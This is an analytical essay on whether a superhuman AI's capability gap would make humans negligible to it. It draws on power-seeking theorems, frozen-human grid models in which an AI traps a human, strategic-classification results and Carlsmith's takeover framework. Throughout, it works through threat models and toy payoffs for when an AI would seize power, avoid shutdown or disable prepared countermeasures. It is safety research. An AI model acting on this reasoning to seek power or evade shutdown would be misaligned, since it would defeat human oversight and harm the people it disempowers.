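# Whether a Large Capability Gap Turns Humans into Mere Environment for a Superhuman AI

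## What it means to treat people as part of the environment

In AI safety research, power-seeking means that an AI system gains or keeps control over resources, people or its own continued operation because that control helps with nearly any goal it might have. Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell have all argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Since 2019, a small body of mathematical work has made the idea precise. Most of it describes a single agent in a world that runs on fixed rules.

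People and institutions respond to bids for power rather than following fixed rules. An officer who attempts a coup may end up in prison, and a company that tries to corner a market can expect lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. Strategic cost is what an agent loses because others respond to its bid for power by resisting, striking first, retaliating or ending cooperation. Among humans, this cost is often high enough that an agent does better by holding back than by trying to seize power.

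One argument is that a far more capable AI would escape this burden. The argument depends on the capability gap, meaning how far an AI exceeds humans, acting together, at planning, prediction, persuasion and speed of action. If the gap is wide enough, the AI could foresee what people would do and get round it so easily that it would plan around them much as a road builder plans around terrain. The mathematics of the lone agent would then describe its incentives after all. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "environment" means, and the word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

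### Parametric and strategic choice

Rational choice theorists distinguish parametric from strategic choices. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) calls a choice parametric when the chooser treats the surroundings as fixed, meaning that they may be uncertain but do not respond to the chooser. A choice is strategic when the surroundings include other people who choose based on what they expect the chooser to do.

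Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, uses the example of a party that Jane wants to attend only if Brian stays away. Suppose Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza. Jane's choice is then parametric, because she can't affect whether Brian goes and only has to estimate the odds. Now suppose Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there. Each must now guess what the other will do, and no pair of decisions satisfies them both. If both go or both stay home, Jane wishes she had chosen differently, and if only one of them goes, Brian does. Gauthier requires strategically rational choices to form an equilibrium, in which each person's choice is a best response to the others' choices. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though Jane and Brian can reach theirs only by choosing at random.

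A parametric environment can consist entirely of people. Gauthier's example is the perfectly competitive market, where a firm takes wages and prices as given and maximises profit. It deals with thousands of other choosers but never has to think about what any of them expects it to do. The market is fixed for the firm because the firm is too small to move a price, so nobody has reason to respond to it. An AI making a bid for power, by contrast, would be the most consequential actor in the situation. If people become a fixed environment for it, the explanation must be something other than its own insignificance.

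Gauthier took the distinction from the social theorist Jon Elster, who also noticed that the word "environment" is ambiguous. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster discusses how a species evolves in response to its environment. It may face a changing climate that it does not affect, or other organisms that are also evolving, partly in response to it. He distinguishes a parametric environment, a strategic one and one that changes from outside causes. An environment can therefore change and still be "fixed" in the sense that matters for power-seeking, which is that its rules do not change in response to the policy the agent adopts. Even a climate that swings wildly is fixed in this sense if the creatures living in it do not affect it.

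The sociologist Max Weber proposed to explain the Austro-Prussian campaign of 1866 by working out what each commander, Moltke and Benedek, would have done with full knowledge of his own and his opponent's situation. Elster later objected, in a chapter for Stephen Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), that each commander had to imagine what the other was imagining, and so on without end. Many games have several equilibria, and in some three-person games any behaviour at all is consistent with equilibrium. In such games, more reasoning power does not by itself reveal what an opponent will do, because rationality does not single out one answer. An AI might still predict people well from their habits and records, but it would need that evidence about those particular people in addition to its superior grasp of strategy.

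### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. A Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent following a policy. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities for which state comes next. A reward function scores the states, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward. A Markov game extends this model to several agents. The next state depends on all their actions, so each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies.

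Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work entirely with the single-agent model. They understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense, and a person in physical restraints has little of it. Their formal measure, written POWER, averages over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

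Here V(s, R) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if R is its reward function. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot change, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a simple example, an agent with more options has more POWER. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so this agent's POWER is 2/3.

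The theorems generalize this. Suppose the futures open to the agent from one state include a copy of all the futures worth choosing from another. Then, of all the ways to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Under further conditions on the layout of the environment, actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal, counting shuffles in the same way. For very patient agents, which care only about average reward over the long run, Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies tend to steer towards larger sets of possible end states. Shutdown is a single end state, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

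The results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), extends them to a wide range of decision procedures that fall short of optimal. Turner and colleagues admit that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others, which is the most important gap here. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies gather resources at the expense of other agents in the environment, but they present this as an extrapolation. They could hardly have proved it in their setting, because their model has only one agent.

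The philosopher David Thorstad points to the same gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He notes that POWER measures how well placed an agent is to reach its goals, and an agent could want to be well placed to help humanity or save the whales. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might close options off, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. His other objection is that the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. Suppose the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering that network. A defender can plausibly reply that a sophisticated agent would see those states as similar and value them similarly, but this reply gives up the counting of options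 that produced the original conclusion about shutdown. Any inference from these theorems to real AI systems therefore depends on a description of the world that the theorems do not supply, and that description has to include how people behave.

### The premises of the claim

Step by step, the argument that a capability gap removes strategic cost runs like this:

1. The AI predicts how people would respond to its actions.
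2. It can avert those responses, or absorb them, cheaply.
3. People hold nothing that the AI needs.
4. No other player can check it.
5. So its strategic costs vanish, and the results about a single agent apply to it.

Informal versions of the argument tend to treat prediction and prevention together. In his thesis, Turner responds to the suggestion that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. He argues that because a human has thought of this and the AI is by assumption smarter than any human, it "would consider and prepare for shutdown attempts". Considering an attempt is a matter of prediction, but preparing for it is a separate task that could be easy, difficult or impossible depending on who controls the switch.

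The premise about need does not follow from intelligence, since even a brilliant prisoner depends on the guards for food. A capability gap between an AI and humans also does not settle whether another player could intervene, because there may be a peer AI, another system close enough in capability that its responses matter. An AI for which all four premises held would have something close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

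Even then, the conclusion concerns only how much the AI would lose by acting against people. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but that he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The four premises describe an AI that could get away with acting against people, but they don't establish whether it would want to, which depends on what it values and how much.

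### Predicted, frozen and negligible

To call people "mere environment" for an AI can mean that their responses are predicted, that they are frozen, or that they are negligible.

An AI predicts people when it foresees their responses. Having this knowledge does not change the responses. A burglar who knows for certain that the alarm will ring and the police will arrive in four minutes still does not have time to empty the house.

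People are frozen when their responses do not adapt. They may react to what the AI does, but they react by a rule that stays the same whatever policy the AI adopts. A frozen policy is exactly this, another agent's policy held constant while the first agent optimises against it, and a formal model by Harris and Suo treats human behaviour in this way. The mathematical convenience is considerable. If the other player takes action b in state s with a fixed probability π(b | s), those probabilities fold into the rules of the world:

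T(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

P is the probability of reaching state s′ when the first agent takes action a and the second takes action b. T is the probability of reaching s′ when the first agent takes action a, averaged over the second agent's actions. This averaging turns the two-player game into a single-agent decision process, so theorems about single agents apply.

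Treating people as part of the environment does little to settle whether an AI would seek power, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts pursue the player and kill on contact. The ghosts are part of the fixed dynamics, yet the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid them, since a dead player has no further options. If people reliably shut down any AI that makes a bid for power, their policy can likewise be held fixed and treated as part of the environment. The single-agent results still apply, and the theorem about avoiding shutdown implies that restraint is optimal for most goals, because a bid for power would lead to shutdown.

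It is also unclear whether real people can be treated as fixed. Unlike Pac-Man's ghosts, which respond to where the player is, people respond to what sort of player they think they are facing, and they change their locks or their laws once they have seen a policy at work. A similar worry arose in the debate over Gauthier's moral theory. Gauthier defended a certain disposition for dealing with others by asking which disposition a person would choose if everyone else's were held constant, making that choice "the sole variable in a fixed environment". Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens to the argument if other people's dispositions depend on one's own. It seems natural to assume such dependence when an AI chooses a policy in full view of governments, engineers and other AI systems, though concealment might prevent it for a while.

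People are negligible when their responses change nothing that matters to the AI. They can be negligible even if they are unpredictable and adapt. Fish scatter from a passing tanker in patterns nobody on board could forecast, and over generations they may learn to avoid the shipping lane, but the captain plots the same course. Being predictable and unadaptive also isn't enough to make something negligible. The burglar can predict what the alarm will do, and the alarm doesn't adapt, but it still protects the house.

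The claim about the capability gap concludes that strategic costs vanish, which requires people to be negligible and not just predictable. A cost remains even if the AI can predict it or it follows an unchanging rule. The premises about cheap aversion, need and other players are meant to connect prediction to negligibility.

### A worked example

A made-up example shows how much each step contributes. An AI can hold back, which is worth 0.6 to it, or try to seize power, which is worth 1 if nobody opposes the attempt and 0 if people do. People would oppose an attempt half the time.

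| What the AI can do | What it chooses | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither foresee nor avert opposition | Always holds back, since seizing yields only 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Foresee opposition perfectly | Seizes when unopposed, otherwise holds back | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Foresee opposition and avert it at a cost of 0.1 | Always seizes, paying 0.1 when opposition would come | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95 |
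| Act in a fixed environment that contains no opposition | Always seizes | 1 |

Foresight alone leaves the people concerned worse off. An AI that never seized power now does so half the time, whenever it sees that nobody will stop it. The other half of the time it still holds back, because it would lose everything if people opposed it. Foresight lets the AI choose when to act, but opposition still limits it, so it gets 0.2 less than it would in a world with no opposition.

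The figure of 0.8 also assumes that people continue to be ready only half the time. If they learn that the AI strikes whenever they are unready, and arrange to be ready nine times in ten, an AI with perfect foresight averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. If they are always ready, it averages 0.6, the same as it did with no foresight.

Averting opposition helps the AI more than foreseeing it. If averting opposition lowers the AI's result by 0.1, an AI without foresight that does so every time gets 0.9, while one with perfect foresight but no way to avert opposition gets 0.8. An AI with both gets 0.95, because it skips unnecessary precautions. But if averting opposition lowers the result by more than 0.4, the AI does better by holding back, which gives it 0.6, and an AI with foresight gets 0.8 again. The size of this reduction therefore determines whether the AI is cautious or always seizes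 power. Intelligence may make the reduction smaller, but it also depends on who controls the machines, the electricity and the weapons.

The example also shows that the claim, as usually put, is stronger than it needs to be, because seizure can become the better choice before strategic costs vanish. If people would oppose the AI less than 40% of the time, seizing power without predicting whether they will is worth more than the 0.6 from holding back. Sobel makes a related observation about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does. A prisoner who simply maximises can therefore decide without forming any expectation about the other, even though the other's decision greatly affects the sentence. Similarly, if an opposed seizure is worth 0.7 instead of 0, seizing is better than holding back whether or not people resist. The AI then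 seizes power every time, even though resistance lowers its average payoff by 0.15, to 0.85.

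## A formal model in which human behaviour is frozen

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used a frozen policy to model a human who shares a world with an AI that learns much faster. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals are served by many of the same means, and it underlies the worry about power-seeking. The work belongs to a series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, whose key question is whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default.

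The argument for treating human behaviour as frozen is an analogy with evolution. Humans learn so much faster than species evolve that a person can treat nature as fixed. An AI computes at electronic speeds, so a powerful AI would learn so much faster than a human that the human would seem fixed to it.

### How the model works

The model has two agents, H for the human and A for the AI. A state s records the situation of both agents, which on a grid means where each one is standing. They choose their actions at the same time. Each has its own reward function, R_H or R_A, which gives every joint state a score. The modeller draws the two reward functions together from a joint distribution, D_HA, which determines how far the agents' goals tend to agree. For each pair of reward functions, the calculation has four steps:

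1. The AI acts at random, choosing each available action with equal probability. Harris and Suo call this its seed policy. The human learns π_H, the policy that is optimal for R_H in those conditions. This represents a person alone in nature, before anyone has built the AI.
2. The modeller freezes π_H.
3. The AI learns π_A, the policy that is optimal for R_A against π_H.
4. Both agents follow these policies, and the modeller works out how much reward each can expect from every starting state.

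Averaging over many pairs of reward functions gives each agent's POWER:

POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over D_HA of [V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over D_HA of [V_A(s | π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)]

V_H(s | π_H, π_A) is the total discounted reward the human can expect from state s onwards when the human follows π_H and the AI follows π_A. V_A is the AI's total under the same two policies. The discount rate γ, the subtracted starting reward and the factor in front do the same work as in Turner's single-agent measure. (Harris and Suo's main text subtracts R_A in both formulas, apparently by a slip, since their technical appendix has R_H in the first. Both rewards average 1/2 in their experiments, so the numbers come out the same.)

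The two formulas look alike but measure different things. The AI's policy is optimal against the human it faces, but the human's policy was optimal only against an AI that moved at random, so it stops being optimal once the AI has learned. POWER_H therefore measures how well people would do if they kept their pre-AI habits after a capable AI had adapted to them. POWER_A is close to the original single-agent measure. For each frozen π_H, the AI faces a Markov decision process, and when the two agents' goals are independent, POWER_A is the AI's single-agent POWER averaged over those processes.

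Freezing the human also avoids a mathematical difficulty. Single-agent POWER uses the value of optimal play. For two agents who adapt to each other, the natural counterpart is the value at a Nash equilibrium, but a game can have several equilibria with different values, in which case POWER would have no single value. Because it freezes the human, however, the model is of little use for analysing contests between roughly equal players, such as an ordinary game of chess.

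### Results on a small grid

The first two-agent experiments use a 3×3 grid. Each agent can stand in any of the nine cells, even one the other agent occupies, so there are 81 joint states. Each agent's reward for each joint state is a random number between 0 and 1.

When the agents always have identical reward functions, they have identical POWER in every state, because they move together and collect the same reward at every step. The human's POWER is 0.9139 when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, but 0.9206 when they swap places. The human gains more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own because only the AI's policy fits the situation.

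When the goals are independent, meaning that neither agent's reward function can be used to predict the other's, the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states is about −0.5. States that give one agent more POWER therefore tend to give the other less. The human has the most POWER when it stands in the centre and the AI is stuck in a corner. Harris and Suo call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default.

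The human's prospects depend on the AI's position, but the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human stands, probably because the AI can exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly. Of all the results, this one comes closest to the idea of people as mere environment. The same pattern appeared often, though not always, in other experiments.

Some agreement between the agents' goals removes the conflict. To measure how much is needed, the modellers gave the agents identical reward functions with probability β and independent ones otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose from about −0.5 at β = 0 to 1 at β = 1, and crossed zero at about β = 0.2. That threshold depends heavily on how the goals are mixed. An AI with β = 0.2 has exactly the human's goals one time in five and unrelated goals the rest of the time, which is different from an AI that always shares some of the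 human's goals. Correlation is also a poor measure of alignment in general, because even when the overall correlation is high, the AI's highest rewards could fall in the human's worst states, and an AI that maximises reward would head for those states.

The figure of −0.5 also depends a good deal on how the rewards are defined. They attach to joint states, so each agent has random preferences about where the other one is. As Harris and Suo point out, whenever the AI moves, the human faces a different set of rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other on this grid, and the correlation over the 81 states would be exactly zero. The goals in the experiment are statistically independent, but they conflict because each agent's goal depends on the other's position.

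### A maze in which the agents can block each other

The later experiments use a maze with 31 open cells on a 7×7 grid, with independent goals throughout. If the agents can share a cell, there are 961 joint states. If they can't, there are 930, and each agent can physically get in the other's way. Harris and Suo ran both versions with short-sighted agents, which care almost entirely about the next step or two, and with far-sighted ones. The correlations between the human's POWER and the AI's were as follows:

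| Agents | Can share a cell | Block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduces conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose options when they stand next to each other and so share an interest in keeping apart. For far-sighted agents, blocking makes conflict worse, because the AI can trap the human in a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. The AI's POWER is highest in the states where it is about to be able to do this, and the human's POWER is much lower in those states. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

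When the human and the AI can come into physical contact, the human's position also affects the AI's POWER. A short-sighted AI has less POWER beside the human, since even a human with a frozen policy can block a doorway. A far-sighted AI has more POWER when the human is where the AI can trap them. The human's position did not affect the AI's POWER in the earlier experiments partly because the human could not obstruct the AI.

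These correlations don't measure how much the human could lose. In one comparison from the maze without blocking, a short-sighted human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, a drop of about 4%. The correlations also don't show how often an AI with a particular goal would push the human into a worse position, because POWER averages over many goals. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and note that real rewards are sparser than the evenly spread ones they used.

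### What the model assumes about people

The model assumes that the AI has perfect information about the relevant parts of the human's policy, so the AI can predict the human perfectly from the start. It also assumes that the human, while learning, never considers that a capable AI might exist. Someone who learned to get around a maze beside a machine that moves at random has no reason to avoid dead ends. The human therefore walks into the trap, and the AI's speed has little to do with it.

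Changing the seed policy would separate the two explanations. If the human had learned beside an AI that tried to trap it, π_H might well include avoiding dead ends, and freezing that policy would preserve that precaution. In early tests, Harris and Suo found that the seed policy affected results fairly strongly. Humans who had learned against a deterministic seed were easier for the AI to exploit than those who had learned against a random one. They haven't published those data, and all their reported results use the random seed. But the tests suggest that what people have prepared for matters even when they can't learn anything more once the AI arrives.

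The modellers regard their set-up as useful for the limiting case but not for the transition towards it, when people learn more slowly than an AI but still have time to respond. Frozen human behaviour is an assumption of the model, so the model can show what would follow if a capability gap froze human behaviour, but not that a gap would do so.

### What an advantage in learning speed achieves

Software can update faster than people can, but the faster learner does not necessarily get the outcome it favours. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies a decision-maker with an algorithm, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, and a population of people who change their behaviour to get better results from it. Most earlier work treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move.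 The bank leads by publishing its rule, and the applicants follow.

Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time, and they show that the side that updates less often becomes the leader and the other the follower. Suppose an email company retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. Between any two changes by the spammers, the filter has time to reach its best response. The success of a new batch of spam therefore depends on the retrained filter, so a sensible spammer chooses messages with that filter in mind.

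Zrnic and colleagues cite a real example from ride-hailing services like Uber, drawn from research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson. Drivers sometimes log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, then log back on to collect them. Although the algorithm is much faster than the drivers, they can exploit it because it responds quickly and predictably.

In these terms, the frozen human in Harris and Suo's model is a leader who doesn't know that anyone is following. This can change the outcome, as in a small variation on the earlier example of an AI deciding whether to seize power. The AI's payoffs are the same (0.6 for holding back, 1 for an unopposed seizure, 0 for an opposed one), but people can now post guards beforehand. They get 1 if they post no guards and the AI holds back, 0.8 if they post guards and it holds back, and 0 if it seizes power. If people have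 never considered the AI, they post no guards, so it seizes power and they get 0. If they expect it to respond to their choice, they post guards, so it holds back and they get 0.8, even though it learns just as fast as in the first case.

Speed is still useful in a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Zrnic and colleagues note that following is never worse than leading in such a game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who has to show their hand first will lose every round to an attentive opponent.

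When the interests of the two sides partly overlap, both can do better if the slower side leads. In one example, a decision-maker uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's characteristics, which people can change, up to a limit, to get a higher prediction. With the limit at 2 and the true effect of the characteristics scaled to 1, people gain 0.5 on average if they lead and 0.4 if they follow. The decision-maker's loss, apart from random noise, is 0.25 if people lead and 0.4 if the decision-maker leads. People change their characteristics less when they lead, because they expect the decision-maker to discount heavy manipulation.

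This result has two limits when applied to an AI that might seize power. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the slower side learns over many rounds which moves draw a good response. People may not get many rounds, so they would have to predict the AI's response. The faster side can also choose to lead by slowing its updates if that suits it better, whereas people can't speed up to match an AI.

Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar question about species that evolve at different rates. Species in conflict generally have to evolve quickly just to keep their place. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, found an exception in mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, where the slower-evolving species can get the larger share of the benefits. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, describe a model in which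 the fast-adapting species becomes highly cooperative while the slow one gives little in return.

Being slower isn't always an advantage, though. According to Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, faster evolution can win when many individuals interact at once, even where slower evolution wins between two. For predators and prey, *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* gives numerical examples in which either species can be ahead. Natural selection has no foresight, so these models don't apply directly to people and AI systems, but they count against the assumption that the faster learner always wins.

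### What happens when people adapt

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, reject the idea of a frozen world altogether. Their position paper criticises a way of building AI that they call solipsistic, in which developers train and test systems on data, reward models and benchmarks that never respond to the system. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other algorithms observe it and adapt. The probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s then depends on the system's policy π:

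P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a)

The other agents now behave differently, although the laws of physics are the same. This is called endogenous non-stationarity, meaning that the rules the AI faces change because of what the AI does. For example, spammers learned to exploit the PageRank search algorithm, search companies changed their algorithms in response, and the spammers adapted again. Financial regulators have also rewritten their rules several times in response to algorithmic trading.

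From this Trivedi and colleagues draw a stronger claim, that optimisation by one party is self-undermining. The harder an AI exploits regularities in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change it, and the sooner the regularities disappear. In their formal version, θ stands for the settings that determine the AI's policy, and J is the reward the AI can expect once it is in use. Changing θ affects J in two ways:

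dJ/dθ = direct effect with everyone else's policy fixed + sum over other agents j of (effect of j's policy on J) × (change in j's policy as θ changes)

The appendix lists four conditions: the other agents choose best responses to the AI's policy; those responses change smoothly as θ changes; with the other agents' policies fixed, changes that improve the AI's results in training also improve its results in use; and the other agents' adaptations hurt the AI. Under these conditions, the direct effect of such changes is positive and the indirect effect, through the other agents' responses, is negative. If the other agents respond strongly enough, the indirect effect outweighs the direct one, and changes that improve the AI's results in training worsen its results in use.

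This argument is sound within its limits, but nearly all of it depends on "strongly enough". The appendix treats a large response as a sign of aggressive exploitation, although the size of the response depends at least as much on the people responding. Harder exploitation gives them a stronger reason to adapt without giving them the means. It is plausible that larger capabilities bring larger responses, but the proof assumes a large response and doesn't derive one from capability.

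The condition that adaptation hurts the AI is also doubtful for an AI that seeks power. Several of the paper's examples concern people who become less capable as they rely on a machine. Habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and radiologists who work with AI diagnosis may lose the ability to catch its errors. Trivedi and colleagues count this as self-undermining because the system ends up working with less skilled people. But an AI that sought control would gain from people who could no longer manage without it. The indirect effect would then be positive, and adaptation would speed the AI up.

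The result is also limited to an AI that keeps following its training signal. An AI that allowed for people's responses would stop before it lost more from them than it gained. Suppose an AI exploits people to a degree x between 0 and 1, they resist to a degree kx, and the AI keeps x(1 − kx). An AI trained on records from before anyone resisted sets x to 1. If k is 1, it ends up with nothing, while an AI that expects resistance sets x to 1/2 and keeps 1/4. If k is only 0.2, the AI that expects resistance also sets x to 1, and it keeps 0.8. In this example, even an AI that understands people perfectly shows no restraint unless k is above 1/2.

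Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even an AI that could foresee every adaptation would lack legitimacy if it imposed outcomes without letting people contest them. This argument doesn't depend on people's responses being strong, and it has considerable merit as a standard for how societies should use AI. But an AI that wanted power for its own ends would care about legitimacy only if losing it led people to resist or stop cooperating, so the argument would again depend on how effective their response was.

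### If people adapt too slowly

The number k in the example measures how strongly people have responded by the time it matters to the AI. If they barely adapt, k is close to 0 and the indirect effect in the formula almost disappears, leaving the direct effect with everyone else's policy fixed, as in Harris and Suo's model. Their model assumes that people don't adapt at all, while the formal result in Trivedi and colleagues' appendix assumes the opposite extreme, that everyone reaches a best response. Neither includes the time that adaptation takes.

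Trivedi and colleagues recognise that developers can change a model within days, while new skills, laws and social norms take weeks, months or years. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a day from exploiting people until they adapt, and loses 2 units a day afterwards. Over 90 days, exploitation brings a net gain if people take more than 60 days to adapt. If the AI could use the first 30 days to remove people's ability to respond, the losses would never begin. The self-undermining argument is therefore strong when an AI has to face people's responses for a long time, as it would if it set prices or recommended videos, but much weaker when an AI could seize power quickly and irreversibly.

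People who learn slowly can still respond quickly if they prepare the response in advance. Stock exchanges took months to design circuit breakers, but these rules automatically halt trading when prices fall too far, even though traders can read them beforehand. People could prepare similarly for an AI's bid for power by limiting what the system can reach and setting up automatic shutdowns. These measures would work at machine speed even if nobody learned anything new during the bid, provided that people had anticipated the kind of attempt the AI would make and that the AI could not disable the measures first.

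## How an overwhelming advantage changes the incentive to seize power

The idea that the strong hold back only when the weak can hurt them is much older than AI. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks humans ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but would not be bound by justice towards them, and that the creatures could not own anything. They would have to hand over whatever humans wanted, and human kindness would be their only protection.

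Hume held that the rules of justice, and of property in particular, exist because they are useful. If nature gave everyone more than enough, nobody would bother with property, and after a shipwreck people may seize whatever will save them. Rules protecting creatures who can't resist would be of no use to the strong, who suffer no inconvenience from breaking them, so Hume finds no place for justice in human dealings with such creatures. He also finds none in the life of an imagined solitary being that needs nobody else and loves only itself. It would put itself first on every occasion, because holding back would serve no purpose. That being is much like the lone agent in a Markov decision process.

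The creatures are still more than objects because, as Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), they can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. They have something like a social relationship with their masters, but they neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights and duties. The strong can disregard the creatures even though the creatures understand what is being done to them.

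Hume thought Europeans were so far ahead of the peoples they colonised that they were tempted to imagine, wrongly, that they held this position of mastery, and they threw off justice and even humanity. He also observes that men, when united, have the physical force to keep women in subjection, but that women can commonly break up that alliance by persuasion and charm. A belief in one's own superiority can therefore remove restraint even when it is mistaken, and the side with superior force does not always get its way.

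A century earlier, Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), had denied that any such gap exists between individual people. He argued that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger, and that people are even more equal in mind than in strength. Nobody is strong or wise enough to be safe alone, so everyone has reason to seek peace and to give up some liberty if others will do the same. An AI with a large capability gap over humans might foresee a secret plot, and an alliance would not close the gap, because the gap is measured against humans acting together.

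Hobbes also considered what would follow if people were not equal. In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he argues that if one man had held irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit. People give up their natural right to rule others only because they can't enforce it. Hobbes is explaining God's right to rule, so this is a claim about entitlement, not a prediction of what a powerful being would do.

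Irresistible power would also remove one motive for conquest. Hobbes argues that people who fear each other have no better protection than anticipation, which means mastering others by force or trickery until no one left is strong enough to endanger them. A being already beyond danger doesn't need to master anyone for safety, though it might still do so for gain, or for the pleasure that Hobbes says some people take in conquest. An AI with an overwhelming advantage would therefore have less to fear from seizing power, but it would also have less to fear from leaving people alone, unless it expected them to catch up or build something that could threaten it.

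### What the choice depends on

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a framework for weighing such motives in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He thinks writers on AI risk, including himself in earlier work, have relied too loosely on instrumental convergence. An AI has some reason to seek power if power would help it achieve its goals, but whether it does so depends on all its reasons.

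In his terms, an AI goes rogue when it seeks power in problematic ways that nobody intended. He considers AIs that can make and carry out plans, and that care about results far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. Such an AI compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. His example is an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false identity. Apart from her chance of success, four things matter:

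- her satisfaction, meaning how happy she would be to carry on with her job;
- her ambition, or how much she wants $10 million for use as a fugitive;
- her inhibition, or how much she minds what she would have to do along the way, such as lying and stealing;
- her failure aversion, or how much she wants to avoid an attempt that fails, which could mean anything from a hack that nobody notices to arrest.

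The company and the police reduce her chance of success, make failure worse, and make the money less enjoyable if she gets it. Without these deterrents, she would still dislike lying and be satisfied with her job.

Seizing power can also reduce the value of what is seized. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a country that could conquer its neighbour only by destroying the neighbour's people, infrastructure and resources. An AI that relied on people to run power stations and chip factories might face a similar problem.

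He calls efforts to shape what an AI wants motivation control, and efforts to shape what it can do option control. Societies use both against theft by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. A growing capability gap mainly weakens option control, because the AI finds ways around the restrictions people impose. The gap does not by itself change what the AI wants.

### When takeover is easy

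Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk work best for an AI that could take over the world extremely easily and in an extremely wide variety of ways, which is a somewhat stronger position than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires. Ease and variety usually go together, but they have different effects on whether the AI would choose to seize power.

An AI that can take over easily hardly needs to consider what happens if it fails. If it has many routes to takeover, its inhibitions are less of an obstacle, because it can probably find a route that respects them. An AI that refuses to lie might find a plan without lies, or one that deceives people in ways it does not count as lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem, because when developers block one plan, the AI turns to the most similar plan they have not blocked.

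That leaves only the comparison between ambition and satisfaction, so even a slight preference for having taken over is enough to motivate a takeover. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is asked to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded.

The paperclip case shows that even an AI with a very modest goal can have a reason to take over, though a weak one. If the AI is already 99.9999% sure that it has made its paperclip, takeover can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. That is reason enough if takeover has no downside for the AI. But even a faint dislike of something takeover requires would lead it not to take over, if that dislike outweighs the one-in-a-million improvement.

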